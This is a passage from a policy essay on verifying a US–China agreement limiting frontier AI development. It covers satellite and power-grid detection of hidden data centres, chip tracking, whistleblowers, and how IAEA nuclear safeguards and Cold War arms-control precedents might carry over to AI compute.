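In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union gave this kind of spying legal protection in the SALT I agreement, which froze their numbers of missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited their missile defences. Both committed each side not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that arms treaties from SALT I to New START prohibited such interference. However, the 1972 agreements let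 each side continue its existing construction practices and did not provide for inspectors. China joined none of these treaties, so it and the United States would have to negotiate new commitments of this kind.

In 1972, the SALT I negotiators froze launchers rather than missiles because analysts could count silos and submarines in satellite photographs but could not see missiles in storage. A silo has one obvious purpose, whereas a data centre can do many kinds of work and looks the same from above whatever its chips are doing. An agreement that relied on satellites alone would therefore have to limit how much computing power each country had, rather than how the country used it.

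Other signs of AI development fill some of this gap.

| Sign | Location | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling | Yes, for large sites | Power capacity, and from it a rough number of chips | Heavy cooling suggests AI, but not which kind of work |
| Electricity use | Yes, with the utility's data | Power drawn | Detailed readings can help separate training from serving customers |
| Chip sales and supply chains | Usually only the owner | Number and type of chips | No |
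| Published research | The institution | Little | Methods and aims, while researchers still publish |
| Staff movements | The employer or city | A rough idea | A guess from people's specialities |
| Intercepted signals and human sources | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Whistleblowers | As far as the person knows | As far as the person knows | Often the best evidence |

### What satellites show at Horinger

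Analysts can identify a large data centre's main halls, electrical substation, cooling equipment and rows of backup generators in sharp enough satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee and found inconsistencies between companies' announcements and what was visible on the ground. Analysts can therefore use images to check what companies disclose as well as to learn some of what they don't. But the study also cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who warn that images do not readily show how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they use.

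Analysts have to infer those figures. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, does this for one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye first measured the cooling units in commercial satellite images, then estimated how much heat the units could remove and, from that, the power available to the computers. The site has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers, so they left it out as unlikely to house powerful AI chips. The other two contain four finished buildings with an estimated capacity of 286 megawatts.

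They then looked for signs of activity. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and another shows the coloured "ghosts" that appear around the tower fans when the blades are moving. They concluded that three of the four buildings were running.

The images could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips went into service four months after sale. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

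The comparison with the United States is more certain than the estimate of Horinger's capacity. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of its estimated range.

Satellites also gave early warning. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. A rival watching the site would have had time to respond. But some of the evidence came from Chinese government notices, which a government that wanted to hide a site would not publish. For example, Epoch AI expects the fourth building to start running in December 2026, partly because a local government announced that the building had passed a completion check in September.

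Estimates for the whole of China vary much more than those for Horinger. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published figures for the country's total data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. Its own count of more than 1,000 facilities came to over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. These totals include non-AI capacity, so they do not show how much of either country's capacity could train a frontier model.

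Outsiders can find a data centre without learning who uses it, because AI companies often rent computing from other firms under terms that are sometimes secret. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that, even with a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". This is a problem even in the United States, where permits and company documents are comparatively easy to get. An American analyst studying a Chinese site has less information to work with.

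### Following the chips

Chips leave a trail of sales and shipments before anyone installs them, but these records are much better at showing who owns the chips than where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) used Epoch AI's data to assess how many of the world's AI chips an outsider could account for. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that owned them. It had identified the buildings that housed only about 3 million (15%), although its search for buildings covered only large facilities.

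The other 4.5 million chips include 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million belonging to a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, though this figure is a rough judgement. They treat it as an approximate limit on the size of any hidden cluster. If every missing chip were as powerful as an H100, together they would have about twelve times Horinger's computing power, so the limit is not very reassuring. It also covers only chips without a known owner, and a government could use chips belonging to a well-known domestic company for a secret project.

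Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Several data centres can work together on one training run, so finding the largest building may not be enough. Advanced chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, three firms make the specialised memory in frontier AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced processors. If these firms cooperated, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

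Most of these companies are in the United States or countries friendly to it, so the US government can see more of the global supply chain than the Chinese government can. The advantage is smaller for chips made in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of its 910B chips by the end of March 2026, but US officials cannot check those figures against Huawei's own records.

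Knowing who bought the chips does not reveal how they are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without customer checks like those Washington proposed for cloud companies in 2024, or a similar measure.

### Publications, staff and intelligence

Scientists sometimes reveal a secret programme when they stop publishing on a subject. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. A lack of publications is weaker evidence in AI, because American laboratories already withhold many methods for commercial reasons. Publications are more useful for finding people who openly ignore a ban. The International Atomic Energy Agency searches scientific literature as part of its nuclear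 safeguards, and Scher thinks an AI inspectorate could easily do the same.

Staff movements may reveal a project that publishes nothing. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. If dozens of well-known researchers left their jobs within a few months and stopped appearing at conferences, an intelligence agency would have reason to investigate. Financial records could reveal large purchases of chips or a burst of hiring. These signs will weaken as AI systems do more of the research, because running more copies of a model involves no job changes or salaries to detect.

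Spies and intercepted messages can reveal what a project is for, which satellites cannot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence among six possible layers of verification for large-scale AI, and treats satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. But it also describes the effectiveness of intelligence as unclear and hard for third parties to verify. A government may lose its source if it publishes an intercepted message, but unless it publishes, other countries have to take its word. They have reason to hesitate, because American and British intelligence was wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2002.

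Anyone can buy the same commercial satellite image and check it, so the decision to disclose no longer rests with governments. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* describes how private organisations exposed Chinese missile sites, regardless of what Beijing and Washington might have preferred. Such disclosures can push leaders towards confrontation, according to the article. Accusing a country of hiding an AI data centre could do the same, especially if the site later turned out to be an ordinary data centre.

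Whistleblowers can explain what a building is for and name the people in charge. A data centre needs researchers, operators, equipment suppliers and air-conditioning technicians, any of whom may notice something. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, expects whistleblowers to provide information that foreign inspectors could not get otherwise. Scher suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

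Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large project than a small one because more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it is about 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. Baker and colleagues likewise say that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of a violator's accomplices. A government can discourage reporting by choosing loyal staff and punishing those who talk. Open countries do this too. Israel jailed the nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he told a British newspaper in 1986 about the country's nuclear weapons programme.

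Whistleblowing to a rival state is also hard to distinguish from spying. An engineer in Hangzhou who told the US government about a secret training run would be committing a serious crime under Chinese law, and an American engineer who told the Chinese government about one would also face prosecution. An agreement could help by naming a neutral body to receive reports and requiring both governments to protect whistleblowers. Outsiders would still find it hard to tell whether a secretive government was complying.

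### Why smaller sites escape notice

Whether satellites can detect an AI data centre depends mainly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect those above roughly 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that large usually needs big cooling towers, although its computers may fit in a building of only 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

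At a tenth of this size, a data centre can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. At a hundredth, it fits in a 12-metre container and needs no distinctive equipment outside. There are also more places to check when smaller data centres are included. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

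The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, in which a computer program learned to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all those below, but there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies with better images and other sources may find smaller sites. The figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with deliberate concealment, outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Horinger falls within that range.

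More efficient chips let a violator fit more computing into a site that satellites might miss. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the computing available from the same power grows about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years. Chinese sites are easier to detect for now because Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same computing. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, so a 10-megawatt site with the same equipment would hold only about 4,800.

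Better training methods are a further problem because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability, so a limit meant to prevent that capability has to fall too. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts the current gain at about threefold a year. At that rate, a dangerous model that takes 10,000 H100-equivalents to train this year would take about 1,100 in two years. Satellites can usually find a site of the original size but would usually miss the smaller one. Restrictions on research might slow the decline. If they held the gain to 50% a year, as Parshall assumes, the same model would need about 4,400 after two years.

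Restrictions on AI research would be hard to enforce because much of it needs few chips. Scher cites an analysis which found that around half of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Researchers still need far more chips to test whether a method works at full scale, so a secret project becomes easier to find as it approaches the frontier.

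Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as thresholds fall, finding hidden computing is the part of enforcement most likely to fail. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared data centres are less likely to fail, because inspectors know where to start.

### Searching the power grid

All chips need electricity, and Parshall's November 2026 study examines whether a country could use its power grid to find clusters too small for satellites to detect. It focuses on distributed training, in which many small groups of chips, which Parshall calls "islands", each train a copy of a model and periodically exchange their results. The smallest island in the study has 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered.

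An island of that size draws about 26 kilowatts with its cooling, around 20 times as much as an average American household. It also runs day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing. US government survey data suggest that about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but few of these have such a steady load. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six did. Parshall concludes from this comparison that a utility could almost always identify an island that had its own meter.

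The country could use utilities' measurements of feeders, the power lines that supply groups of customers, instead of reading every customer's meter. Using data from the California Institute of Technology's campus, Parshall found that a 26-kilowatt island switching on would be clear at night but could be hidden by ordinary daytime changes in power use. Comparing meters at several points on the grid removes much of this noise, because the readings downstream should add up to the reading upstream. BC Hydro, the main utility in British Columbia, used this kind of comparison against cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and reduced the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 illegal sites at the peak, each using about as much power as a 16-chip island.

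An island of chips that shares a larger customer's electricity meter is harder to find. Parshall counts the places that could conceal one and calculates how many an inspector would have to visit, but doesn't claim to detect the island directly. Parshall assumes that the island uses no more than a fifth of the host's power, since a larger share would attract attention. About 235,000 American sites could host a 16-chip island, but fewer than 1,000 could host one with 2,048 chips.

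A violator who splits chips into small islands therefore has more places to hide them, but must also use more of those places. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 131 islands of 16 chips running for two years. If inspectors visited 2,649 of the possible hosts at random each year, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one island over those two years. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

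| Training run (operations) | H100 chips needed over two years | Power | 16-chip islands needed | Yearly inspections for a 95% chance of finding one | Yearly inspections in the hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | About 20,000 | 32 MW | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |
| 10²⁶ | About 2,000 | 3.2 MW | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁵ | About 200 | 0.3 MW | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |

The last column assumes that small islands can draw power through the meters of much larger customers, their hosts. The number of inspections needed rises roughly ninefold when the training run shrinks from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, because inspectors have a tenth as many islands to find among the same number of hosts. At 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, the hardest case would take more inspections than OSHA carries out.

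These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right site always recognises an island. If inspectors recognised only half of them, they would need about twice as many visits to catch a run spread over many islands. Even after they found one, the rest of the network would keep running until investigators traced it. But the calculation also leaves out the chance that someone reports an island. Parshall expects each island to need about one hands-on repair a year, and electricians, internet suppliers and the host's own staff might notice the equipment. Using smaller islands would increase the number of potential whistleblowers.

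### Checking the largest example

Parshall also considers a single hidden site that completes a run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in California's law. An H100 can perform up to 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, a fast but coarse form of arithmetic. Parshall assumes that training achieves 40% of this speed, a share known as utilisation, without interruption for 740 days, or 6.39 × 10⁷ seconds. The number of chips needed is

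10²⁷ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 6.39 × 10⁷) ≈ 19,800.

A site with 20,000 chips would use about 32 megawatts, at about 1.6 kilowatts per chip including cooling. This is well above the 10-megawatt minimum for satellite detection.

If utilisation were only 20%, the same run would need about 39,500 chips and up to 63 megawatts, though power might not quite double because chips draw less while waiting for data. Training at 16-bit precision, which runs at half the speed on an H100, would double the number of chips again at the same utilisation. A real site would therefore probably be easier to see than Parshall's assumptions imply.

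Newer chips have the opposite effect. Parshall's figures for Nvidia's efficient liquid-cooled servers imply that such a site would need about 19 megawatts, which satellites could still detect. To obtain these servers or their equivalent, a violator would need other countries' export controls to fail or a domestic industry that could match Nvidia's chips.

The two-year duration matters more than either of these assumptions. Parshall based it on how long a run can last before a later one, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. That limit is about two years if an agreement has already slowed AI progress, but about four and a half months at today's pace. Finishing 10²⁷ operations in four and a half months would take roughly 107,000 H100s and 170 megawatts, so a country racing in secret without an agreement would need a site with more computing power than Horinger. An agreement that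 slows everyone else down makes violations harder to detect, because a violator can train more slowly on fewer chips.

### Who has to supply the meter readings

The grid study depends on American meters, building surveys and utility records, and Parshall limits its conclusion to domestic cases where the authorities trust the measurements. The US government could use this method to look for an American company breaking the rules, subject to legal limits on searching customers' data, but not to monitor China from outside.

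China would have to provide the grid readings, and its largest grid companies are state-owned. If the government were running the secret project, American analysts would be relying on data from the party they were investigating. The United States could ask to install its own meters on Chinese power lines, but this would require an agreement and regular access, so it would no longer count as a national technical means. Detailed grid data would also show an enemy which lines and substations to attack, so the United States would be as reluctant as China to share it.

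## What nuclear inspectors check, and what carries over to AI

When observation from outside is not enough, countries can agree to inspections. The largest existing inspection system covers nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that countries do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons. In 2024 it applied these checks, known as safeguards, in 190 states, and it reports more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. Politicians and AI executives have often discussed creating an "IAEA for AI".

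Most of these states accept safeguards because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Every other member must put all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards.

### From a declaration to a conclusion

Safeguards begin when a state tells the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what nuclear material it holds and, on a standard questionnaire, how each plant is laid out and how material moves through it. Under IAEA guidance, these declarations are the basis for all later verification.

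The plant's operator then keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does. For each accounting area, over a set period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 120 kg and measures 478 kg at the end, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Small differences are normal because instruments are imperfect and material sticks in pipes, but in a large plant they can be big enough to hide a theft. Reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, usually have a discrepancy of 0.5–1% of the plutonium that passes through them, according to *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium, would therefore have a discrepancy of 4 to 8 kg. Some commercial plants are ten times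 larger.

Inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count and weigh items, measure their radiation and send some samples to a laboratory. Because inspectors can't always be present at every plant, some plants use mailbox declarations (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, 2019). The operator records the weight and enrichment of each uranium cylinder in an agency computer, cannot change the entry afterwards, and must keep the cylinder on site for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive at random and measure the cylinders they find. Because the operator doesn't know which ones they will check, it has to record all of them truthfully. Inspectors can't always arrive by surprise, though, because airlines send passenger lists ahead and border officials can delay an inspector long enough for a plant to hide evidence.

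Between visits the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container but does not stop them from doing so. By the end of 2016 the agency had 1,436 cameras at 266 facilities in 35 states. If monitoring lapses, inspectors lose "continuity of knowledge" and may have to measure everything again. This happened in Iran after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear plants in June 2025 and the agency withdrew its inspectors. A year later the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that returning inspectors would first check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

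Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect the microscopic particles that nuclear processing leaves behind. These particles are hard to clean away, and a laboratory can measure the isotopes (forms of an element with different masses) in a single one. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so highly enriched particles at a plant that declared only low enrichment need explaining. Rosenthal and colleagues describe how such samples cast doubt on Iran's declarations in 2004. Iran once refused to allow sampling and agreed only after it had dismantled the equipment at one site and renovated another.

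Roughly once a year, the agency combines these findings with open sources and information from other governments to draw a conclusion about each state. The basic conclusion is that declared material has stayed in peaceful use. A "broader conclusion" extends this to all nuclear material in the country, declared or not. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency had reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had signed the necessary agreements. Even the broader conclusion rests on finding no sign of hidden activity, which doesn't prove that there is none.

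### How the agency decides how often to inspect

How often inspectors visit depends on how much material a bomb needs and how long a state would take to make one. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates the time needed to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else.

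| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
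| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The timeliness goal is the longest time that a diversion of one significant quantity should go unnoticed. To meet it, inspectors need to check separated plutonium about twelve times a year, spent fuel four times and low-enriched uranium once. The agency can allow longer gaps in states for which it has reached the broader conclusion.

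Inspections in Iran fell far behind the one-month goal. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, containing up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency reminded Iran at the end of July that the one-month goal had passed. By November, inspectors had not seen the material for five months.

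Cochran considers the goals too slow even when inspectors meet them. A state that had prepared everything else could shape the metal in seven to ten days, well within the month between inspections. In 1945 Los Alamos finished the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A faster alarm would still leave little time for diplomacy, so safeguards work mainly by making a state expect to be caught.

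The quantities are also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Energy Department uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the agency's figure. If the agency adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its budget is already short. The thresholds therefore partly reflect what member states will pay for, and a compute threshold that required inspections would face the same pressure.

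### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Before 1991 the agency had found no diversion of the nuclear material that Iraq declared. After its defeat in the Gulf War, Iraq had to accept inspectors with far wider powers, who uncovered a large secret weapons programme. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written for the US Congress, noted that part of this programme had operated close to research sites under safeguards. The agency had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but had no reliable way to check whether they were complete.

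States had disagreed for two decades about whether the agency should look for undeclared material. Rosenthal and colleagues recount that West Germany and Japan wanted safeguards to cover only declared material, partly because they felt that searching for anything else would cast doubt on their honesty. The United States argued that a duty to safeguard "all" material had to include concealed material. The discovery in Iraq settled the argument and led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a model for supplementary agreements with individual states.

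A state that adopts the protocol must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. But states do not have to adopt it. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016, then stopped in February 2021.

In North Korea the declaration itself was false. In 1992 the government said that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. Inspectors could test this because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.35 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. If *R* is the ratio of americium-241 atoms to plutonium-241 atoms, the time in years is about

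*t* = 14.35 × log₂(1 + *R*).

A ratio of 0.05 means about one year, and 0.16 means about three. The agency's samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years. The samples could not show how much plutonium it had made, so the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT.

South Africa gave inspectors much more help. It had built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, but it didn't admit this history until 1993. The agency then had to check whether South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium, including the metal from the bombs. Inspectors went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant and compared what it should have produced with what the government declared. South Africa also let them visit other sites and talk to people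 who had worked on the programme. The inspectors found no sign that anything was missing, and the agency still safeguards the uranium in storage.

Old production records are never exact, so inspectors also treated South Africa's cooperation as evidence. A government that wanted to show which AI models it had trained would need comparable records, and its laboratories would have to start keeping them before anyone negotiated an agreement.

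### Why the United States offered its civilian plants

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Each has made a voluntary offer under which the agency inspects selected civilian facilities and the state can withdraw material. So for 2024, the agency concluded only that material at the selected facilities had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow (NEI Magazine, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). Similarly, a protocol published by the UK government (2018) requires Britain to report the scale of certain activities only where they are linked to a non-nuclear-weapon state's fuel cycle.

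During the NPT negotiations, West Germany, Japan and others objected that inspections would cost their nuclear industries money and expose their trade secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem. In response, President Lyndon Johnson offered in December 1967 to open all American nuclear facilities to inspection except those with direct national security significance. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980. The arrangement made inspection easier for other countries to accept, but it could not show that the United States was limiting its weapons and was never meant to.

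A similar offer might help with AI. If American companies opened some commercial data centres to foreign inspectors, Chinese companies could no longer object that inspection burdened only them. But NPT inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons don't acquire them. Under an AI agreement between the United States and China, inspectors would have to check the two countries that lead the field, and they could not establish that either had declared everything by visiting only civilian sites chosen by the host.

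### How far chips resemble uranium

Inspectors need something physical to count, and chips are the obvious candidate because data and algorithms are much harder to control (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

| | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Few countries can produce it | Few companies can make them |
| Counting | By weight, with some error | One by one |
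| Trace of forbidden use | Particles that can reveal enrichment or reprocessing | None comparable |
| Legitimate use | Power, research and medicine | Most AI services and much scientific computing |
| Switching to forbidden use | Days to a year | Possibly hours, by loading other software |
| Result | Each bomb needs more material | Anyone with the model's weights can copy them |

In one respect a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, because both are durable equipment that an operator can use repeatedly. Centrifuge plants are also easy to hide. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's estimate that a plant able to make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year would probably need less than 100 kilowatts and about 500 square metres. 100 kilowatts would run roughly 60 H100 chips with their cooling, and is far below what satellites can pick out at a data centre. Nuclear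 inspectors can also look for such a plant by tracking the uranium it needs. A hidden AI cluster needs electricity and data, which are available almost everywhere, so once the chips have disappeared inspectors have no controlled supply to follow.

AI training's lack of a physical trace matters most after a violation. Particles on a wall can reveal enrichment from years earlier, even if the operator has falsified the records. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has only answered customers' questions, and the operator can erase the logs. Electricity meter readings may survive, but Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

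Timeliness goals are also harder to set for AI. Suppose an agreement treated a training run of 10²⁶ operations as its significant quantity. With H100s working at 40% of their top 8-bit speed, the run would need

10²⁶ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 1.46 million chip-days.

A site with the estimated computing power of Horinger, 81,000 H100-equivalents, could finish the training run in about 18 days. Monthly inspections, the standard for separated plutonium, might miss the whole run. If training methods improved threefold in a year, the same site could reach the same capability in six days. The agency has not changed its significant quantities for uranium since 1980, because the amount needed for a bomb does not fall every year. An AI inspectorate would have less time to detect a run each year and would probably need continuous monitoring at large sites.

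Late detection is even worse for AI because model weights can be copied. A state that diverts 8 kg of plutonium has enough for perhaps one bomb, and inspectors can still guard the rest. But once a developer finishes a forbidden model, it can copy the weights elsewhere, so locking up the original data centre would not undo the violation.

### Rating the agency's tools one by one

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses the IAEA's tools separately instead of asking whether the whole institution would work for AI. It lists 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states and sorts them by whether the information comes from the state itself, the agency's own fieldwork, or other sources. It looks for an equivalent of each tool for model development and for compute, then assesses feasibility by how technically complex the tool is, whether it needs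 cooperation between countries, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could start. Three examples received different overall ratings.

| Agency tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source database | Public collection of model releases, research, company statements, leaks and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish extra information on compute, incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium |
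| Physical inventory listing | Confidential list of every chip and other hardware in a data centre | Low |

The agency's database gathers news, scientific papers, social media posts and other public material twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard it. Krawec rates an AI version highly because independent researchers could build one without permission from any government or developer. Epoch AI already does part of this work by keeping public records of chips and data centres.

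Under voluntary reporting, a state can give the agency information its agreement doesn't require, such as shipping routes for nuclear trade, or it can report monthly instead of yearly. AI developers do something similar when they publish test results with a new model. They can also stop publishing them, which helps explain the medium rating.

The hardware inventory gets a low rating because no central body has the power to demand one, not because of how hard it is to count chips. The rating may be too pessimistic for two countries, since the United States and China could exchange confidential inventories under a bilateral agreement without a world agency.

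The ratings measure how easily someone could adopt a tool, not how much it would prove. The database is easy to build because it uses only public information, but that also means a careful violator could keep secret work out of it. An inventory would give inspectors a claim to check in person. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has yet tried the AI versions of these tools against a government that wanted to cheat.

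### The case against an "IAEA for AI"

The IAEA depends on a political bargain that would be hard to repeat for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised help with nuclear power. An AI agency would have to inspect the two leading rivals, the United States and China. The United States also restricts China's access to chips, so it is withholding the most obvious reward for accepting inspection.

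Governments also have not agreed on what an AI inspector should look for. Experts dispute which training runs or capabilities are dangerous, whereas highly enriched uranium is dangerous whoever holds it. AI could advance too quickly for governments to negotiate an answer in time, given that the International Atomic Energy Agency was 40 years old before it had the Additional Protocol. Even with clear rules, the agency cannot force a country to admit inspectors. North Korea refused the inspections that mattered most, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025. Almost a year later, Kelly reported that Iran still had not told the agency how much of its enriched uranium had survived or where it was.

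Critics also object that private companies develop most AI, whereas the agency deals with states. This objection is weaker, because private companies also run many nuclear plants, and their governments answer to the agency for them.

These are good reasons not to copy the institution, but they do not apply equally to its methods. Krawec takes no side on an "IAEA for AI" and argues that people who dismiss the idea usually do so without examining individual tools. Mailbox declarations, for instance, could work between two governments. A data-centre operator would commit to a record of each job its chips had run, keep the supporting data for a fixed time, and let inspectors choose which jobs to check.

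The agency's rules for centrifuge plants are also useful because centrifuge designs are closely guarded. In the early 1980s six countries, including the United States, West Germany and Japan, worked out an approach that allows a limited number of surprise visits to the halls where the machines run. The visits are frequent enough to deter secret production of highly enriched uranium, and the procedures limit what inspectors learn about the machines. Seals offer a model for monitoring devices on chips. Ansari argues that such devices need not withstand every attack by a government as long as tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find.

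Nuclear inspection tools applied to AI would still need an agreement between the countries involved. An inventory is of little use unless inspectors can enter the building, and a broken seal matters only if the other side will respond. Argentina and Brazil, each long suspected of seeking nuclear weapons, made such an agreement in 1991, creating a joint agency to inspect both countries' nuclear material several years before either joined the NPT. They also invited the IAEA to inspect alongside it, so they never relied on mutual inspection alone. Their military governments had fallen and relations had improved before the inspections began, so it is unclear how well their example applies to the United States and China.

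## Arms treaties between open and closed states

The United States and the Soviet Union are a closer precedent for an American agreement with China than Argentina and Brazil, because they began inspecting each other while they were still rivals. They also differed in openness. Journalists and members of Congress could find out a lot about an American missile plant, while the Soviet Union closed whole towns to foreigners. Soviet leaders refused inspections for decades, then accepted them in 1986 and 1987.

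### From refusal to Stockholm

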